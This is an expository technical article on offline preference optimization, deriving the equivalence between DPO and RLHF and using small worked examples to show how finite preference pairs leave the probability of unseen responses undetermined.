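# Offline preference optimization: the gap between its theoretical optimum and training on a fixed dataset

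## How language models are trained on preference pairs

Offline preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate network to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The paper proved that the two methods produce the same model under ideal conditions. Real training does not meet those conditions, because the comparisons are finite in number and often contain responses that another model wrote. The trained model can therefore differ greatly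 from the one in the proof.

### The policy and its starting point

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response gives the probability of the response. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one:

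$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Researchers call $\pi$ a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats each token as an action and the text so far as the situation in which the model takes it. Much of the theory instead treats the whole response as a single action, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) does. This is a fair simplification because the model's own choice of tokens is the only source of randomness as it produces a response. The number of possible responses is then finite but extremely large, and their probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others.

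Pretraining on large amounts of text yields a policy that continues text plausibly but doesn't necessarily answer questions. Developers therefore apply supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labelers to fine-tune InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the *reference policy*, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Preference training starts from the reference policy, which stays fixed, and is meant to keep the trained policy close to it.

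### What a preference pair records

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. For both people and models, telling a good response from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this as a core reason why preference data works so well.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The prompt asks for places to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame and begins to describe the cathedral. The other advises the user to avoid Paris and visit the French countryside. The judge prefers the first response.

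A preference pair records only which of two responses was preferred. It does not show how much better that response is, or whether a third response, such as a short itinerary with opening hours, would beat both. The preferred response may also be incorrect. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from the comparison even if every response to the prompt is wrong.

A second language model can replace the person who compares the responses, and in mathematics a program can pair an answer that matches the known solution with one that does not. Sometimes the way a pair is made determines in advance which response is preferred. Lambert describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asking again without that condition. The poem that obeys the condition becomes the preferred response to the original prompt, and the other becomes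 the rejected one.

### Rewards and the training objective

To get from comparisons to something a model can maximize, both RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards fixes the chance that a judge prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

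Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is higher by 3, it has a 95% chance. The model allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse response but, as Song and colleagues note, it does not allow for circular preferences, where response A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A group of judges with different tastes can have such preferences.

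The aim of training is a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from the reference policy. Formally, RLHF seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\rho$ for the distribution from which the prompts come, and $r$ for the reward: the true $r^*$ in the ideal problem, an estimate of it in practice. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

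$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This version is called *reverse KL*, and it averages over responses from the policy being trained. The forward version swaps the two policies and averages over responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues emphasize this difference. Samples collected once from the reference policy are enough to estimate the forward version, but estimating the reverse version requires new samples from the policy being trained, because that policy keeps changing.

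Suppose the Paris prompt had only two possible responses, the reference policy gave each of them half the time, and the reward was 1 for Notre-Dame and 0 for the countryside. A policy that recommends Notre-Dame 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, and its reverse KL is about 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is under 0.04, so this policy scores much higher than the reference policy. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is about 0.74, which is more than the 0.4 gain in reward, so the reference policy scores higher.

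Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The estimated reward is accurate only for responses similar to the ones used to estimate it, so a policy that moves far from them may produce bad text that scores highly. The penalty also preserves variety, since maximizing reward alone could make the policy converge on a single high-scoring answer.

### Two routes from the same pairs

RLHF optimizes the objective directly. Developers first fit a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. They often build it by adding a layer to the fine-tuned language model, and they train it to maximize the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the recorded judgments. Then the policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the score minus the penalty.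 Early RLHF most often used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update.

InstructGPT was trained this way. Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model to labelers' rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. During PPO, the policy therefore learned about human preferences only through the reward model.

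Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes a lot of compute because it involves several large networks and requires the policy to generate text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable.

DPO fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the reference policy. The constant $\beta$ scales this comparison. Training gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. A short derivation links this procedure to the RLHF objective. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a related method, uses the same pairs but pushes the gap between the two responses towards a fixed margin. Lambert stresses that such direct methods address the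 same objective as RLHF with the same data.

### What "online" can mean

Researchers usually call DPO offline and RLHF online. These terms cover at least three separate questions, and readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

Offline training uses responses gathered in advance, while online training gathers new ones as the policy changes. The difference is a matter of degree. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran DPO on responses from a copy of the policy and varied how many training updates passed before the copy was refreshed. Training is offline if the copy is never refreshed, since all the responses then come from the starting model, and fully online if it is refreshed after every update. The paper also tested intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates, which it calls semi-online.

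Responses are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained, and off-policy if they come from another source or a much earlier version of that policy. Guo and colleagues divide the mismatch between the dataset and the policy into an initial shift, which exists if another model wrote the dataset, and a gradual shift, which develops as training changes the policy. The initial shift is easy to detect. When Guo and colleagues measured how probable various responses were under GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, text from Google's PaLM 2 was clearly less probable than GPT-2 Large's own.

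Rafailov and colleagues anticipated the initial shift. Their basic recipe samples the pairs from the reference policy, but they expected users to prefer existing public datasets. If the model that generated such a dataset is unavailable, they advise fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, so that the reference policy at least resembles the source of the data. Neither approach prevents the gradual shift. By the strict definition of Guo and colleagues, even pairs sampled from the starting policy become off-policy after the first update. Lambert reports that practitioners commonly use "on-policy" more loosely for preference data, to mean only that the responses come from the current family of models.

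Whether the model being trained wrote the responses does not depend on when they were collected, though in practice the two tend to go together. For example, a run that gathered new responses every hour from a different model would be online and off-policy.

The question of where judgments on new responses come from gets the least attention, but it may be the most important one for comparing the two routes. One option is to collect *new labels*, which are fresh judgments from a person, a model or a checking program. Guo and colleagues sample two responses from the current policy, have a larger language model choose between them, and apply a DPO update to the result. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in rounds, where each round samples a batch of responses from the latest policy and the judge gives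 new preferences on them.

The alternative to collecting new judgments is to reuse the old ones. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an iterative form of DPO that first fits a preference model to the offline pairs. That model then labels newly sampled responses, and DPO trains on them. The new labels are therefore extrapolations from the original dataset. Guo and colleagues count both approaches as online feedback, though they acknowledge that a reward model fitted to old pairs has to score responses unlike those in its training data.

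The difference matters because a new label adds information about the judge's preferences, while a score from the old reward model only extrapolates from existing labels. If online training with new labels beats offline DPO, the extra information might explain the whole advantage. A ready-made reward model falls between the two. Lanchantin and colleagues used one to score responses to everyday instructions, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. That model was trained on judgments from outside the run, but nobody judged the new responses. For mathematics, they used a program that compares each answer with a known solution, which does supply new labels.

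Five common set-ups answer the three questions differently:

| Set-up | Offline or online | Who wrote the responses | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Offline | Usually other models (off-policy) | Labels that came with the dataset |
| DPO on pairs sampled once from the starting model | Offline | The starting policy (on-policy at first, then less and less) | One round of labelling before training |
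| DPO repeated in rounds | Online, in batches | The policy at the start of each round | New labels, or a reward model fitted to the old pairs |
| DPO with continuous sampling | Online | The current policy (on-policy) | New labels, or a reward model |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | Online | The current policy, or one a few updates old | A reward model fitted to the old pairs |

These categories overlap because RLHF can also use new labels. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can collect more comparisons on the best current policy, fit a new reward model and run PPO again, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models.

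Offline DPO is most cleanly compared with PPO using a fixed reward model, because both can start from exactly the same pairs. In reinforcement learning, online methods usually have an advantage because they get new information. A program that learns a game by playing it receives the true score of every new move it tries, while a program that studies old games does not. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, observe that RLHF has no such advantage, since its reward model is trained on the same comparisons that the offline method uses. Sampling and scoring a million more responses adds no information about what the judges like. If both methods use the same pairs and share an optimum, why should their results differ?

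## The exact equivalence between a reward and a policy

RLHF and DPO share an optimum because a simple formula gives the best policy for any reward, and that formula can be solved for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model and obtained a loss that contains only the policy. The derivation needs little more than logarithms and treats each prompt separately.

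### From a reward to the best policy

For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is one sum over responses:

$$J_x(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The policy that maximizes it is a reweighted copy of the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)$$

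The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. It predates DPO, and Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) credit it in *Explicit Preference Optimization* to reinforcement learning papers from 2007 and 2019.

To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Putting this in place of the reward in $J_x$ leaves

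$$J_x(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer. Any other policy has a lower objective value, by exactly $\beta$ times the divergence.

Suppose the Paris prompt has three possible responses: the one that recommends Notre-Dame, the one that sends the user to the countryside, and an itinerary with opening hours. The calculation below uses $\beta=1$.

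| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notre-Dame | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| Countryside | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| Itinerary | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 3.137$, and the best attainable score is $\log Z = 1.143$. The reference policy scores 0.9. A policy that always gives the itinerary gets the highest possible reward, 2, but a penalty of 1.609 lowers its score to 0.391.

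The probability of the Notre-Dame response drops from 0.5 to 0.433, even though judges usually prefer it to the countryside response. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is 1.143 here. A preferred response can therefore become less probable even when training works perfectly, so a drop in its probability doesn't by itself show that something went wrong.

For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids computing the sum by approaching $\pi^*$ gradually, through sampling and small updates, while DPO uses a loss in which $Z(x)$ cancels.

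### From the policy back to the reward

The rearranged formula expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Hu and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds for any reward $r$, including the judges' true reward $r^*$ with its optimal policy. Anyone who knew that policy could recover the reward from it, except for the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt but not on the response.

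The last column of the table shows the result for the Paris prompt. Each value is 1.143 lower than the original reward of 1, 0 or 2, but the differences between the values are correct. The itinerary is 1 above Notre-Dame and 2 above the countryside.

Losing the constant changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. If we added 5 to all three rewards, the probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on differences between rewards. The optimal policy would stay the same because the extra factor of $\exp(5/\beta)$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and group rewards into classes whose members differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each class contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some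 policy $\pi$. Rewards of this form can therefore represent every set of Bradley–Terry preferences.

### The loss that results

When the formula above replaces both rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

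The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. It then chooses the parameters that make the recorded judgments most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $i$ for the number of the pair, the DPO loss over $N$ pairs is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta\big(x^{(i)},y_w^{(i)}\big)-\hat r_\theta\big(x^{(i)},y_l^{(i)}\big)\Big),\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

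This is the loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward model's output. Researchers call $\hat r_\theta$ the *implicit reward*. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693, on every pair.

A theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states the ideal result in a form that is easy to check by hand. If judges prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $p$, then

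$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The itinerary's reward is 1 higher than Notre-Dame's, so judges choose it 73.1% of the time, at odds of 2.718 to 1. Under the reference policy, the itinerary is 0.4 times as probable as Notre-Dame. Multiplying the odds by 0.4 gives 1.087, the ratio of 0.471 to 0.433 in the table. The judges' choices and the reference policy are enough to find this ratio without a reward model or $Z$.

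### Why the source of the pairs drops out

In Hu and colleagues' version of the set-up, the reference policy generates both responses in every pair. The ideal result does not need this. Consider two responses that judges have compared so often that the share of wins equals the true probability $p$, and let $u$ be the gap between their implicit rewards. The average loss on this pair is

$$\ell(u)=-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u),\qquad \ell'(u)=\sigma(u)-p$$

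The slope is zero only where $\sigma(u)=p$, meaning the gap between the implicit rewards equals the gap between the true rewards. For the itinerary and Notre-Dame, the loss is 0.693 at a gap of 0, falls to 0.582 at the correct gap of 1, and rises to 0.855 at a gap of 3. The 27% of judgments that go the other way keep the gap from growing further.

The whole loss is a sum of such terms, each weighted by how often its pair occurs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one set of rewards minimizes every term at once. Changing the weights therefore changes the value of the loss but not the policy that minimizes it. That policy is the same whether the pairs come from the reference policy, another company's model or a uniform random choice.

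The pairs do have to link all the responses, but the dataset doesn't need every possible pair. In the Paris example, two comparisons are enough. Comparing the itinerary with Notre-Dame fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 1.087, and comparing Notre-Dame with the countryside fixes that ratio at 4.53. The only three probabilities that have these ratios and sum to one are 0.471, 0.433 and 0.096. They are the same whether the comparison between the itinerary and Notre-Dame makes up 90% of the dataset or 10%. If no pair included the itinerary, the loss would not determine its probability.

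Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, also derive this invariance, but they call it fragile because it relies on the Bradley–Terry model. They show that at the DPO minimum, whatever the preferences, each response's average win rate against sampled opponents must be the same under the fitted rewards as in the data. That average depends on how often each opponent is sampled, so without Bradley–Terry the minimum can change with the sampling.

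A cycle of preferences shows how the minimizer depends on how often each response is sampled. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. If all three responses are equally common in the data, the minimizer gives each a probability of one third. If A makes up half of the sampled responses and B and C a quarter each, solving Chen and colleagues' condition gives C a probability of 0.40, A 0.33 and B 0.27. C gains because it is often compared with A, and judges usually prefer C in that comparison. C is then about one and a half times as probable as B, although judges prefer B to C.

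Not every offline method shares this invariance with DPO. IPO's ideal policy reweights the reference policy by each response's average win rate against the sampled opponents, so it depends on the sampling even when Bradley–Terry holds. In the Paris example, Notre-Dame's win rate is 0.215 higher than the countryside's if the opponents come from the reference policy. The difference shrinks to 0.166 if 80% of the opponents are itineraries and the rest are split evenly. The ranking stays the same, as Chen and colleagues prove it must under Bradley–Terry, but the policy's probabilities change.

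### What the algebra guarantees and what it assumes

If the policy can take any form and the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, minimizing the DPO loss is equivalent to fitting a reward to the pairs and then finding the exact optimum for that reward. This holds even for judges whose choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives, by substitution, a one-to-one match between the best-fitting reward and the DPO policy for a population with differing tastes. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) likewise prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the lowest attainable DPO loss equals the lowest attainable reward-model loss.

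The fitted reward is guaranteed to match the judges' true reward only under five assumptions: preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, labels are unlimited, the data have support on all responses, the policy class is rich enough, and the loss is fully minimized. DPO's minimizer is then the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective for that reward. If a trained model differs from this policy, at least one assumption must have failed, because the substitution itself is exact.

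The theorem also doesn't imply that the shared optimum is a good policy. Hu and colleagues prove that if a reference policy is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, minimizing a loss like DPO's or IPO's cannot improve the policy where it is poor without changing it where it is ideal. RLHF has a similar problem. Its optimum equals the reference policy only on prompts where all responses earn the same reward, so on other prompts it changes even an ideal reference policy.

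If preferences follow the **Bradley–Terry model**, there is a true reward that fits every pair. Otherwise, the fitted reward is a compromise among conflicting judgments, and that compromise depends on the distribution from which the pairs were sampled. The same is true of the reward model in RLHF when it is fitted to the same pairs.

With unlimited labels for a pair, the share of wins in the data equals the true probability. When a pair has only one label, that share is 0 or 1, and widening the reward gap in the winner's favor always lowers the loss a little more, so no finite gap minimizes it.

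A recent challenge to the equivalence concerns this assumption. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail, as it does in the Paris example with $\beta=2$, where the optimal policy's probabilities are about 0.49 for Notre-Dame, 0.18 for the countryside and 0.33 for the itinerary. Judges choose the itinerary over Notre-Dame 73% of the time, but the optimal policy favours Notre-Dame because the reference policy strongly favoured it.

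DPO with unlimited labels has the same minimizer as RLHF. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendix that the substitution is valid whichever response the optimum favours. To prove that the objectives diverge, they start from the RLHF optimum, widen the gap on one pair and show that the DPO loss falls. However, they count only judgments in favour of the preferred response. With such labels, widening the gap lowers the loss whether or not their condition holds, so the condition does not separate the methods. The same labels would also push a separately trained reward model towards an infinite gap. Their argument is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, though it does identify a danger in one-sided data and a reason to doubt that a policy near a poor reference will follow the judges.

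**Support on all responses** requires that the reference policy give every response a positive probability, or the log-ratio is undefined, and that the compared pairs link all the responses. Language models usually meet the first requirement because the softmax that produces their token probabilities never outputs an exact zero. The second is much harder to meet. Xu and colleagues show that every policy RLHF can reach from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some minimizers of the DPO loss when a response has zero reference probability and appears in no pair.

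**A sufficiently rich policy class** means that some setting of the network's parameters gives $\pi^*$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF needs both a reward model that can represent the true reward and a policy that can represent the optimum for it, whereas DPO needs only the policy. If the class leaves out the optimum, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. The result then depends on how often each pair appears, and the two methods may settle on different policies.

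**Full minimization** is easy to state for a table of probabilities, because the loss is convex in the implicit rewards and has no misleading local minima. The loss is not convex in the parameters of a neural network. The updates also get weaker as training succeeds, because each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the other's. This factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.007 once $u$ reaches 5. Real runs also stop early. The DPO experiments in *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *The Importance of Online Data*, used a single pass through the preference data. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, which narrows the policy class.

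### Accuracy everywhere and accuracy on average

Song and colleagues explain why nearly satisfying these assumptions may not produce a nearly correct policy. The usual claim of equivalence requires the implicit reward to be accurate for every prompt and every response. DPO uses supervised learning on its pairs, which can guarantee only a small average error over the distribution that produced the data. Even then, the error is small only up to a constant for each prompt, since comparisons don't determine that constant.

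A small average error can include a large error on a rare response, which the exponential in the formula for $\pi^*$ magnifies. Let $\beta=1$, and suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, so that the optimal policy is the reference policy. One response is bizarre, and the reference policy produces it once in a million samples. Suppose the implicit reward is 15 too high for this response and, up to the constant, exactly right for every other. Weighted by the reference policy, the mean squared error is about 0.0002, which looks like an excellent fit. But $\exp(15)$ is about 3.3 million, so the policy with these implicit rewards gives the bizarre response 77% of the time. A dataset of 100,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy would most likely not include it.

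## What a finite set of pairs leaves undetermined

The DPO loss does not include the probability of a response that appears in none of the pairs. The only constraint on that probability is that all the probabilities sum to one. Policies that behave very differently can therefore fit the same pairs equally well.

### One pair, two policies

Suppose the Paris prompt has three possible responses. One recommends Notre-Dame, one sends the user to the countryside, and one repeats the word "Paris" for a whole page. The dataset contains a single pair, in which a judge preferred Notre-Dame to the countryside. Training uses $\beta=0.1$. The table compares two policies that training might produce, with KL divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

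| | Reference | Near policy | Far policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notre-Dame | 0.49 | 0.882 | 0.09 |
| Countryside | 0.49 | 0.098 | 0.01 |
| Repetition (in no pair) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| Reverse KL from the reference | 0 | 0.36 | 3.2 |

Both policies make Notre-Dame nine times as probable as the countryside, while the reference policy makes the two responses equally probable. The gap between the implicit rewards is therefore $0.1\times\log 9$, or 0.22, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.22)=0.589$ in both cases. Yet the near policy would usually produce Notre-Dame, while the far policy would produce a page of "Paris" nine times out of ten.

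A larger $\beta$ does not distinguish the two policies, since both have a loss of 0.105 with $\beta=1$. More judgments on the same pair don't distinguish them either. If 555 of 1,000 judges chose Notre-Dame, both policies would minimize the loss, up to rounding. Only a comparison that includes the repetition could distinguish the policies.

According to *C2-DPO* (2025), the problem arises because each pair has two probabilities to learn, but minimizing the loss gives only one constraint on them. In the example, every policy of the form $(9t,\ t,\ 1-10t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 0.1 has the same loss, even when $t$ is so small that both labelled responses have almost no probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version that covers DPO, IPO and similar losses. Because each pair constrains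 only one difference between log-probabilities, and there are far more possible responses than pairs, the loss can have infinitely many minimizers, some of which put much of their probability on unseen responses.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small recurrent network on one sequence of actions, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. They repeated this with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops widening the gap once it reaches a set size. With all three, some unseen sequences became substantially more probable while both sequences in the pair became less probable.

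*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. It shows that a policy with nearly minimal loss gets a nearly maximal score on this measure. Both policies in the table score 100% on their one pair. But as Wills and colleagues point out, both responses can lose probability while their ratio shifts toward the preferred one, so a high score does not establish that the policy's responses have improved.

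### What RLHF does with the same pair

A reward model fitted to this pair might output +0.11 for Notre-Dame and −0.11 for the countryside, which is again a gap of 0.22. It also outputs some number for the repetition, although no judge has ever compared it with anything. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these probabilities:

| Reward for the repetition | Notre-Dame | Countryside | Repetition |
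|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.035 | 0.645 |
| 0.66 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.900 |

With a reward of 0, the repetition keeps about 1% of the probability. A mistaken reward of 0.5 raises its share to about 64%, and a reward of 0.66 produces the far policy exactly. RLHF can therefore have the same problem, because its result depends on how the reward model extrapolates from the responses in the pairs to all the others.

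If the preferred responses in a dataset are usually the longer ones, a reward model might score any long text highly, even a page that just repeats "Paris". *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case where limiting the candidate reward functions leads to confident but wrong rewards for responses outside the data. The construction also applies to DPO, because limiting the policies limits the implicit rewards.

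RLHF has a safeguard here that DPO lacks, because its penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, including the repetition. With $\beta=1$, the policy would generate the repetition only 3% of the time despite the mistaken reward of 0.5. The DPO loss, however, is the same for the near and far policies at every value of $\beta$.

### The theorem of Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can reach by optimizing a best-fitting reward model are a proper subset of the minimizers of the DPO loss. Each of these policies minimizes the DPO loss because, by the equivalence, it has the same loss as its reward model. So if PPO can exploit a flaw in the reward model, the resulting policy also minimizes the DPO loss.

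To show that PPO cannot reach some of the minimizers, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses and one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive, so $y_3$ can take the other 90%. PPO cannot produce this policy because the optimal-policy formula multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference gives $y_3$ probability zero. The DPO policy in the table is infinitely far from the reference in reverse KL. Song and colleagues also show that this can happen under partial coverage.

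The counterexample requires a reference policy that gives a response zero probability, but a language model gives every response a positive probability. If the reference policy does so and the reward model can take any form, the two sets of policies are the same. Every minimizer of the DPO loss is then the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the pairs as well as any other. With the reference policy from the Paris example and $\beta=0.1$, PPO would reach (0.1, 0, 0.9) if the reward model scored the unseen response 0.54 above the preferred one and ruled out the rejected one. In practice, the methods differ in which of the many solutions they select.

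The counterexample also needs preferences without noise, because it sets the probability of $y_2$ to zero. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that under the Bradley–Terry model, every response in the data has some chance of winning, so a minimizer of the loss over the full distribution of judgments must keep its probability above zero wherever the reference policy does. This rules out the DPO policy in the table, but noisy preferences still fix only the ratio between the compared responses, not their total probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a case in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$ once and loses to it once, with a third response unseen. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and, as a limit, (0, 0, 1) then fit equally well.

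Xu and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which the reference policy gave every response a positive probability. It had eight prompts and eight possible responses, with one correct response to each prompt, and the pairs covered only some of the responses. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO still learned the correct policy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. The test shows that DPO can favour unseen responses even when the reference policy gives them positive probability. Whether PPO avoids them in other cases depends on the size of the reward errors relative to $\beta$.

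### When each pair has one label

If the pair in the Paris example has only one label, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so even the near policy is not a minimizer. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) explains how this affects $\beta$.

Suppose judges prefer one response to another 80% of the time, and the data reflect this accurately. The ideal policy takes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the reference policy and multiplies it by $4^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the reference. This factor is 4 when $\beta=1$ and about a million when $\beta=0.1$. If every recorded judgment favours the same response, the best ratio is infinite for any $\beta$, so the rejected response's probability goes to zero. Small samples are often unanimous. With an 80% preference, three judgments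 all favour the preferred response about half the time, and a single judgment is always unanimous.

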